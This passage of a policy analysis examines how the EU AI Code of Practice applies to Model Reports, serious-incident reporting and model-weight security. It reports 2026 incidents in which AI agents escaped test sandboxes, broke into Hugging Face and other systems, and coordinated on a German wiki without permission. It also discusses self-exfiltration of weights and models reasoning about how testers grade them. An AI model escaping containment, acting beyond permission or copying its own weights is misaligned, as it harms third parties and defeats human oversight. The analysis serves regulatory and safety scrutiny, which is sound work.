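| Justification for accepting the risks | partial: reasons in the card, with a fuller case on misalignment in a separate risk report | partial: evidence for the safeguards, but no limit stated beforehand |
| Safety margin | partial: a wider margin against jailbreaks | partial: cautious scoring of refusals |
| Conditions under which the justification fails | partial: signs that would change the finding on AI research | partial: no further loss of monitorability |
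| Random samples | open | partial: chosen examples |
| Independent evaluation | present, but not shown for every risk | present, but not shown for every risk |
| Six-month outlook | partial: planned safeguards | partial: news of training for future versions |
| Updates | partial: regular company risk reports | present: a dated changelog |

Anthropic comes close to giving a justification for biology. It explains that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but shares several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new ones. Anthropic therefore applied the same safeguards as for Fable 5. For misalignment, it calls the risk of catastrophic harm low and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report.

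These risk reports are the nearest public equivalent to what Measure 7.2 requires. In one on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by the model contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". That argument covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, not deliberate misuse by people. A Model Report has to justify accepting both kinds of risk.

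Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin" in the Opus 5.5 card. Because of the model's cyber abilities, the company temporarily widened its margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) while it worked to reduce false alarms. This addresses only one part of the margin the Code requires, the allowance for safeguards that fail.

In its finding on AI research, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and says the model remains far from replacing its research staff. The company would have to reconsider the finding if either changed. Measure 7.2 calls for such conditions to be stated explicitly, but here the reader has to infer them.

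OpenAI offers more evidence about safeguards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also covers OpenAI's restrictions on using Astra inside the company, which matches the Code's requirement to describe internal use.

OpenAI's scoring of some tests is the clearest sign of a safety margin. When Astra refused a dangerous task, Martino Lena notes, OpenAI assumed the model could have done it and counted the refusal as a success. This can overstate a model's abilities, but it avoids mistaking refusal for inability. OpenAI also admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and according to Martino Lena it says it won't accept a further loss, which is the kind of condition Measure 7.2 requires. The Code gives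 less legible reasoning as an example of what to report under Measure 7.5.

OpenAI does best on updates. Its changelog has six entries from the card's first month, including a correction to health scores after the company found a misconfigured test and a longer explanation of what its alignment tests can't show. The entries are dated but lack the version numbers that the Code would require. Another entry added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A signatory would have to consider whether such a product materially changed how people used the model and, if so, finish a new assessment before launching it.

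In the same changelog, OpenAI mentions new examples of the model's reasoning. OpenAI chose these examples to show the model reasoning about how its testers will grade it, so readers can't use them to judge how an ordinary test run went.

Neither company publishes a full outlook. Anthropic has a roadmap of planned safeguards and expects to issue a risk report every three to six months, about as often as the Code requires updates for the most capable models. OpenAI has said it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. These announcements cover different parts of the outlook, and neither describes what the next models will probably be able to do.

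Google spreads its material over more documents. Google DeepMind's August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, briefly describes the model's limitations and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more. For acceptable use, it only refers readers to that earlier card. On this checklist, it therefore covers limitations in part and usage rules only by reference. The Code permits such cross-references in a Model Report, but members of the public have to consult more than one document to find the information.

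Test results are also partly present, since model cards summarise them and separate safety reports give them in full, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how Google DeepMind used published research, case studies and experts to work out how the model might help someone cause severe harm with CBRN weapons. The company calls its estimates of that harm "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most. This is close to what Measure 7.3 requires, but the report covers a different model from 3.7 Flash.

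Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* has separate steps for inherent risk, mitigation and residual risk. A company that followed them would have most of what it needed for another item in Measure 7.3, which compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the safety margin, failure conditions, random samples, outside evaluation and outlook are still unresolved.

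Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives one date per card, which may be the date the company published the card or last changed it. The page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025 and doesn't show that its first card came out in April, so readers can't tell from the list whether a card was late. In November 2026, the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro still carried its February date, almost nine months old. If the model was still among Google's most capable after August, the AI Office should have received an updated Model Report, unless one of the exceptions applied.

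### Whether confidential reports make public cards thinner

The Code could plausibly reduce what the public learns. A company that wanted credit for careful testing used to have to publish the evidence, but it can now give the evidence to the AI Office privately and meet the Code's public duty with a short summary. A long system card also has to agree with the company's Model Report, and the easiest way to avoid contradictions is to shorten the system card, which nobody requires in full.

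But companies also have reasons to publish detailed system cards. A company that has written a detailed Model Report can produce a good public version with little extra work. Customers and outside researchers still want to read one, and a card with little detail compares badly with a competitor's fuller one. The blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" in *GPT 5.5*, after reading Anthropic's much longer cards. Both companies have signed the Code, so the Code alone can't explain the difference.

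The evidence so far doesn't show that the Code has made system cards less detailed. Google and Meta drew complaints about sparse cards in April 2025, before they could have put the details in a confidential Model Report instead. More than a year after the duties took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing unflattering results. Anthropic disclosed that in tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. A better test would compare each company's cards for successive flagship models, item by item, starting before August 2025.

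Martino Lena argues that companies present value judgements as technical methods, in long reports as much as in short ones, and that the Code lets them decide how much of this to explain. Her example is OpenAI's scoring of refusals, which reflects a choice about which mistake would be worse. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that each company would have to state its position and others could compare the positions.

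She criticizes the Code a little too harshly here, because a Model Report must explain how the company scored its tests and what safety margin it applied. The AI Office should therefore learn the scoring rule and be able to question it. Her proposal would matter more for people outside the AI Office, who learn about such choices only when a company publishes them.

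## Tracking and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, where harm has already happened, while a Model Report deals mostly with potential harm. Developers report these incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

### What makes an incident serious

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the AI Act's definition in an alert on the reporting rules. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

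- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The firm points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act doesn't specify, for example, how much damage to property is "serious".

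The definition requires actual harm. In draft guidance on a separate reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes an incident, which causes harm, from a "hazard", which could have caused it. The Code similarly uses "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, if a model helps someone plan the sabotage of a water plant and the police arrest him before he tries it, that is a near miss. The developer doesn't have to report the near miss separately but may have to update its Model Report.

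Cybersecurity breaches don't fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident well. The Code sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's list of harms doesn't mention breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms, for instance by exposing personal data that EU law protects.

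The argument is weak for a company that has signed the Code. The Code's examples of a serious breach include the theft of a model's parameters, which may cause none of the listed harms for months. The recitals also require signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The argument is stronger for a company that hasn't signed, because only the Act binds it.

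### Nine items and four deadlines

Measure 9.2, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, lists what a signatory must record and report, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material is available on the model's part in it;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
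7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any related patterns from monitoring after release, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only the first seven items. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify a delay. The deadline depends on the result of the incident.

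| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

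The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after that. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

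The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm, only a suspicion that this is reasonably likely. An awkward effect of the deadline rule is that a company with poor monitoring discovers incidents later and so has a later deadline for reporting them.

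To limit this problem, the Code sets requirements that apply before anyone notices an incident. According to its recitals, logs and other evidence may be overwritten or scattered by the time someone does, so signatories must have a system for keeping them. They must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report them. These outside sources matter most for downloaded models, whose use the developer can't observe directly.

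The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows Commitment 9, but it is meant to show compliance with the Act, so it is also useful to companies that haven't signed the Code. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code's recitals say the same. This gives a company's lawyers one less reason to advise against reporting.

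### What companies reported before the Code

Developers were already looking for misuse of their models before July 2025, and they published some of what they found. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how hackers linked to several governments had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI later published more such reports. Google reported on misuse of Gemini in January 2025, and Anthropic did the same for Claude that spring. The companies monitored usage of their services for signs of abuse and closed the accounts responsible.

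These reports were useful to other companies and the public, but they differ from what Commitment 9 requires. Each company chose which cases to publish and when, and readers usually couldn't tell how long the company had known about a case. The reports also focused on what outsiders had done with a model, so they wouldn't normally have included a case where a model broke into someone else's systems during the developer's own tests.

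Some developers also ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. OpenAI opened one for security flaws in April 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of dangerous requests. Bounties are meant to find weaknesses before they cause harm, so they are a poor way to learn about harm that has already happened.

The Code's examples of monitoring after release include bug bounties, user reports and monitoring of public forums. Commitment 9 requires signatories to consider the same methods for tracking serious incidents. A company with good monitoring therefore already had much of the tracking in place.

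Company frameworks contained much less about notifying governments. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached one of the framework's capability levels and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. xAI's draft framework from the same month listed contacting law enforcement among the steps the company might take if it learned of an imminent threat.

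Anthropic and Google DeepMind tied their notices to a model's capabilities, so even a very damaging accident would not necessarily lead to a notice if the model was below the threshold. xAI's draft was closer to incident reporting, but it described only steps the company might take. None of the three passages set a deadline in days or listed what the authorities would receive.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The duty to report to a regulator by a fixed date was therefore one of the Code's clearest additions to American developers' existing practice.

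### Five cases from 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how the deadlines might work. The table applies the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches to each case, although it is doubtful whether some of them qualify.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | End of the five-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 20 July | 25 July |
| Access to three organisations' systems (Anthropic) | before 30 July | by 30 July | 4 August at the latest |
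| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | 5 September at the latest |
| Takeover of a German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May to 2 July | not public | unknown |
| Activity on the software registry RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | not public | unknown |

The AI Office could not have fined anyone in July for a late report, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The discovery in the Medicare case came in August, so it is the only one of the five that clearly could have started a deadline under those powers.

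Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. That finding should be enough to start the Code's five-day reporting period, since the Code requires a report on a reasonable suspicion.

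OpenAI seems to have acted in time. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission by 21 July, before a deadline of 25 July. It isn't known whether this first contact included the seven items or was only a phone call with a promise of more.

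If OpenAI had sent its first report on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved, an update would have been due by 22 August. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. If it had considered the incident resolved that day, its final report would have been due by 25 October. OpenAI has not made public when it sent its confidential reports or when it considers the incident resolved.

Perhaps OpenAI should also have known sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. These signs came before the attack, so they couldn't have started the deadline for reporting it. But Axios also reports that the agents accessed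 other outside environments. If any of that access amounted to a serious breach, it would have had its own reporting deadline.

**Anthropic's three cases.** Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If Anthropic began the review after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, it found the first case at most nine days before disclosing it. It would have met the five-day limit if it told the Commission promptly, but the date of that contact isn't public. The Code would have let Anthropic report similar incidents together if it met the deadline for the first.

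The delay was much longer for the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, the developer discovered it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. Even if the developer discovered it on 31 August, a five-day limit would have ended on 5 September. A 15-day limit, which applies to serious harm to property, would have been met only if the developer discovered the access on 26 August or later.

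This comparison covers only speed, because the notice went to the Australian government and the Code's deadlines apply to reports to the AI Office. The case for an EU duty to report is weaker here than for Hugging Face, because developers all over Europe use Hugging Face's platform. The Code doesn't limit reports to harm inside the EU, but systemic risk under the Act depends on an impact on the EU market, and access to an Australian portal might have no such impact. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office received a report about this incident.

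Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The wiki was dormant, so the damage was probably small, and the case is hard to fit into the Act's list of serious harms.

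The episode may still be important evidence about the risk of losing control of a model. Large numbers of agents coordinating on an outside website without their developer's permission is a warning sign, even if they damage nothing of value. The reporting duty depends on how much harm an incident caused, so it does not always cover such behaviour. A signatory would instead have to address the behaviour in its Model Report if it undermined the signatory's case for accepting the risk.

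Published accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. ABC Color and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* described it as a report on the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki. In the remarks ABC Color quotes, Regnier doesn't specify which incident the report was about, so he may have meant the Hugging Face attack. He also declined to say when the report arrived.

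Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the RubyGems registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company hadn't filed a formal report. If OpenAI is right, there was no serious incident to report, but if the researchers are right and the attempt failed, it was probably a near miss.

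Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the worst of its known cases and apparently not the others. This is plausible, and the Act does not clearly rule out that reading. However, it means the AI Office may first learn about lesser cases from outside researchers, as it seems to have done with RubyGems. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting misalignment faster, along with further examples of unexpected behaviour by its models.

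Incident reports are confidential, so the public learns about them only when the Commission or the company chooses to disclose them, which makes all of this hard to check. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Under the Code, much of this material would go into the root cause analysis, which only the authorities see.

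### Whether incidents during testing count

Anthropic's three cases and the attack on Hugging Face all happened during the developers' own tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the evaluation was internal and the model was unreleased, and he reads the duty as covering only models already on the market. OpenAI has said that a research model it never released was the main driver of the attack.

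But European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product available in Europe, also took part. If Sol was already on the market at the time of the test, the exemption for work before release shouldn't cover it. The Code requires a report even if a model contributed only indirectly, so Sol's smaller role wouldn't remove the duty to report.

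The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. This limit makes most sense for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to reach the internet. But the reasons for exempting laboratory work no longer applied once the agents were attacking another company's live systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model's escape from a test affects the EU market. Many lawyers disagree, and no court has decided the question.

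Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the recitals, includes development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they have promised to report serious incidents in testing even if the Act wouldn't force them to. It is less certain what the AI Office could do if they broke that promise, because a company could argue that it can't be fined for missing a report the Act never required.

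Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only an unreleased model might not be, because the argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol would not apply. This gap matters because developers run their most dangerous tests before release, often with safeguards switched off. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or separate guidance, how companies should report serious incidents in testing.

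The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said in October, without naming the companies, that the first requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape from. At that stage the Commission had found no breach of the Act by either company.

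## Protecting model weights

A model's weights are its parameters, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's servers, on which many safeguards depend. The developer can't filter a stolen copy's answers, cut off the thief's access or withdraw the copy after an incident. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps a little more, because a stolen copy keeps the effects of that training, but a thief can retrain the copy to remove them.

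If a model's weights are stolen, a company's judgment that the model's other risks are acceptable may no longer hold. For example, OpenAI's limits on who can use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions wouldn't apply to anyone who had stolen the weights. Weights can also be stolen before release, including those of versions a company never intends to sell, such as the versions with few safeguards that evaluators test. The Code includes a reminder to companies to secure the evaluators' access.

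Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable until the developer publishes or deletes the weights. It doesn't cover a model less capable than one that anybody can download.

### The Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory's Security Goal must name non-state attackers from outside the company, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models.

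The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition defines the non-state attacker that a company has to withstand as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but starts with no access to the company. A well-organised ransomware gang would fit this description, while a national intelligence service would have far greater resources.

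The definition of an insider covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have got inside the company, as well as AI models. Insider threats include accidental leaks and what the Code calls self-exfiltration, when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

The Code fixes the size and budget of the outside group, but what such a group can do will change. Ten professionals with a strong AI model can search for software flaws much faster than ten professionals could in 2024. One person directing hundreds of AI agents might be "roughly comparable" to ten experts. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved more than 700 agents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A signatory that met its Security Goal in 2025 may therefore need stronger security to meet the same goal today.

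### Twenty-five objectives in five groups

Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. The table gives an example from each of the appendix's five groups.

| Group | Example of an objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| General security (4 objectives) | Keep intruders off the company's network | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and separate guest networks |
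| Protection of unreleased weights (6) | Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold the weights |
| Access through software interfaces (4) | Reduce the risk that someone extracts the weights | Limits on how much data an interface can send out |
| Insider threats (4) | Stop attackers from getting jobs that give them access | Background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights |
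| Assurance (7) | Find gaps in network and physical security | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers |

The registry comes first in its group because a company can't protect a copy it has lost track of. The same group includes encryption with at least 256-bit security during storage and transport, with the keys held on a dedicated security chip. Because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, the appendix also includes measures to protect them while they are decrypted, such as decrypting them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

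Output limits slow down the theft of model weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, an intruder who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to copy them. At one megabyte a second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice if someone is monitoring the system. For this reason, the assurance group includes tools that detect suspicious activity and a team that responds to their alerts.

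The appendix lists sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can run code without reaching other systems, as a protection against self-exfiltration. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents could get out of such environments. A developer whose agents have escaped can no longer assume that its sandboxes would stop a theft of weights, even though an escape is not itself a theft.

Some of the Code's security measures are weaker than they look. The Code requires independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company judges whether it is. The Code is stricter about outside evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities, so a company could have outsiders test its model for every systemic risk but never have them test the security of its weights.

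### Replacing a listed measure

Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a measure in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same objective, for example because of its organisation or digital infrastructure. The signatory must explain in its Model Report how the replacement works.

For example, the appendix calls for restricted access to data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices. A developer that rents space in another company's data centre may not be able to inspect it, but could arrange for the owner to do so and send it the results. The developer would still have to meet the objective of preventing physical access to the weights.

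The rule keeps the appendix from tying companies to technology that may soon be out of date. It also makes compliance harder to assess. A non-expert can check whether a company requires multi-factor authentication, but judging whether an unusual design protects the weights equally well takes an expert with access to the details.

Companies may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense early in training, when the weights may have little value to a thief. But a model can improve faster than a company can rebuild its security.

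### RAND's five levels

The Code names one outside scale. In its Model Report, a signatory must describe how far its security agrees with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". That 2024 report, from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
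|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber organisations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

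The Code's non-state attacker is almost identical to the SL3 attacker, except that amounts are in euros rather than dollars. The Code's minimum therefore requires companies to stop roughly the same attackers as SL3. Completing Appendix 4 doesn't necessarily bring a company to SL3, because RAND has its own, more detailed list of measures for each level. The Code calls for signatories to compare their security with such guidance but doesn't require them to reach a particular level.

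### Where the three leading developers stood

The companies had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for their unreleased weights. Each of the three earliest policies that METR compared also committed its developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous.

The table compares the public commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2025 with RAND's scale. Only Google DeepMind used RAND's levels itself, so the other placements are estimates.

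| Commitment in July 2025 | Closest RAND level | Against the Code's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard: stop most non-state attackers | about SL3 for outsiders | similar for outsiders, weaker for insiders |
| Anthropic, ASL-4 standard for more dangerous models: stop state-level attackers | SL4 or higher | higher |
| OpenAI, High threshold: "appropriate security controls" during development | can't be placed | unclear |
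| OpenAI, Critical threshold: a standard still to be defined | can't be placed | unclear |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN and cyber thresholds | SL2 | lower |
| Google DeepMind, thresholds for AI research | SL3 for major acceleration, SL4 for full automation | similar or higher |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was the closest to a Security Goal because it named the attackers it was meant to stop, including criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically. From May 2025, it also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights.

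This last exclusion conflicts with the Code, which requires every Security Goal to cover insiders and counts a senior member of the research team as one. Anthropic had practical grounds for the exclusion, since a trusted engineer who knows the defences is much harder to stop than a stranger. But to comply with the Code, it needed a broader goal in its EU Framework than in its voluntary policy.

Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 at its first CBRN threshold, reasoning that a model at that level would mainly help people with low to moderate resources, who were unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This argument assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. But a skilled gang could steal the weights and sell them or put them online, where people who could never have broken in could download them. The Code avoids this problem by applying its minimum to every model that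 the commitment covers, whichever threshold the model has reached.

All three companies tied their security to capability thresholds. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 but kept Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, under a lower standard aimed at opportunistic thieves. The same systems may have protected both models in practice, but Anthropic had promised less for Sonnet 4. The Code introduced a fixed minimum and a duty to explain the security measures to a regulator.

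OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compared better with Appendix 4 than with RAND's scale. It listed controls such as restricted access, layers of defence and independent security audits, which correspond to parts of the appendix's general, interface and assurance groups. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data, which serve the same purpose as the output limits in Appendix 4. Google DeepMind's framework mostly relied on RAND's levels instead of listing its own measures, so readers had to consult RAND's report for the details.

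When the Code appeared, none of the three developers had published enough to check all 25 objectives. All three have since revised or added to their frameworks.

### Missing or secret

A company has good reason not to publish where every copy of its weights is stored, who can access them or how much outgoing data triggers an alarm, because any of these details would help a thief. The Code lets a company leave such details out of its public summary, as long as the AI Office sees them.

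Secrecy about the Security Goal itself is harder to justify. An intelligence service learns little from a statement that a company is trying to keep out criminal gangs, and Anthropic published a much more specific statement. The main drawback of publishing is probably commercial or political, because a company that names only non-state attackers admits that a government might succeed in stealing its weights. A company that publishes no goal may still have one, but the need to protect the weights is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

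Secrecy also can't explain a weak commitment that a company has stated openly. Anthropic wrote that its standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and Google DeepMind wrote that it recommended SL2. The companies may have promised the AI Office more, or done more in practice.

Other omissions are ambiguous. For example, a company that doesn't mention background checks may still run them on everyone. Disclosing that it does so would do little harm, but companies don't normally list every routine personnel policy in a safety framework. The AI Office can settle such cases reliably only by comparing the Model Report with evidence of what the company does.

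### Whether stopping criminals is enough

States are the most capable of stealing model weights. A government could want a leading model for its own cyber operations or to catch up in AI research, and it can spend much more than €1 million. It can also pressure an employee's family or intercept equipment before delivery, which few criminal groups can do. Anthropic's ASL-4 standard and Google DeepMind's highest recommendation both reflected this danger.

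The Code's reference to other expected attackers requires a company to include states in its Security Goal when it has reason to expect attacks from them. Commitment 6 also links security to the rules for accepting risk, so a company that considers theft by a state both likely and potentially catastrophic can't go ahead just because it can stop a ten-person gang. A company with a model as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra would find it very hard to defend a Security Goal that left states out.

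There was still a case for setting the Code's compulsory minimum below SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. If the Code had required SL5 from everyone, companies would have had to stop developing covered models or promise something they couldn't deliver. Strict isolation also slows research, because staff need to work with the weights.

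These are good reasons not to require SL5, but weaker reasons to let the company alone decide which state attackers, if any, to defend against. A developer that names fewer attackers has less security to build, and the public may never see its Security Goal. The Code could have required protection against ordinary state operations (roughly SL4) once a model reached a high systemic risk tier, while keeping the present minimum for less dangerous models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already planned something similar for automated AI research. Under the current text, the AI Office has to challenge a company that excludes state attackers without a good reason.

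### The AI Office's first questions

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right for the first batch because journalists were reporting on it by 26 August.

The Commission hasn't published a list of the companies that received its information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, but most of these requests may not have concerned model weights. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the figure of more than 30 for requests about copyright. A separate set dealt with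 safety and security, and EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models were among the recipients.

Whether a company received a request didn't necessarily show whether it was under suspicion. Virkkunen said the European Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission's help desk for the AI Act describes such technical discussions as a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance.

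Euractiv reports that the Commission asked companies how they protected their models against cyberattacks and secured the physical infrastructure. Virkkunen said the main concern was how they would prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The mention of AI fits the Code's broad definition of an insider. The Commission also asked about outside evaluators' access, how companies responded to safety recommendations from outsiders, and monitoring after release.

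A signatory that has submitted a Model Report should already have given the AI Office much of this, including its Security Goal and the measures that support it. The questions may therefore have gone partly to companies that hadn't signed or hadn't yet submitted a report. The submitted reports may also have been too general. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the requests.

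Accounts differ on how binding the requests are, but they agree that a company takes a serious risk if it gives false answers. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a false or misleading reply. For general-purpose models, it describes requests as legally binding and says that companies can be fined for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first repeat an unanswered request and could fine the company only after that.

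In October, the press began to call the matter an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) used that term on 14 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office, supported by its panel of scientific experts, had asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October reports may partly describe them.

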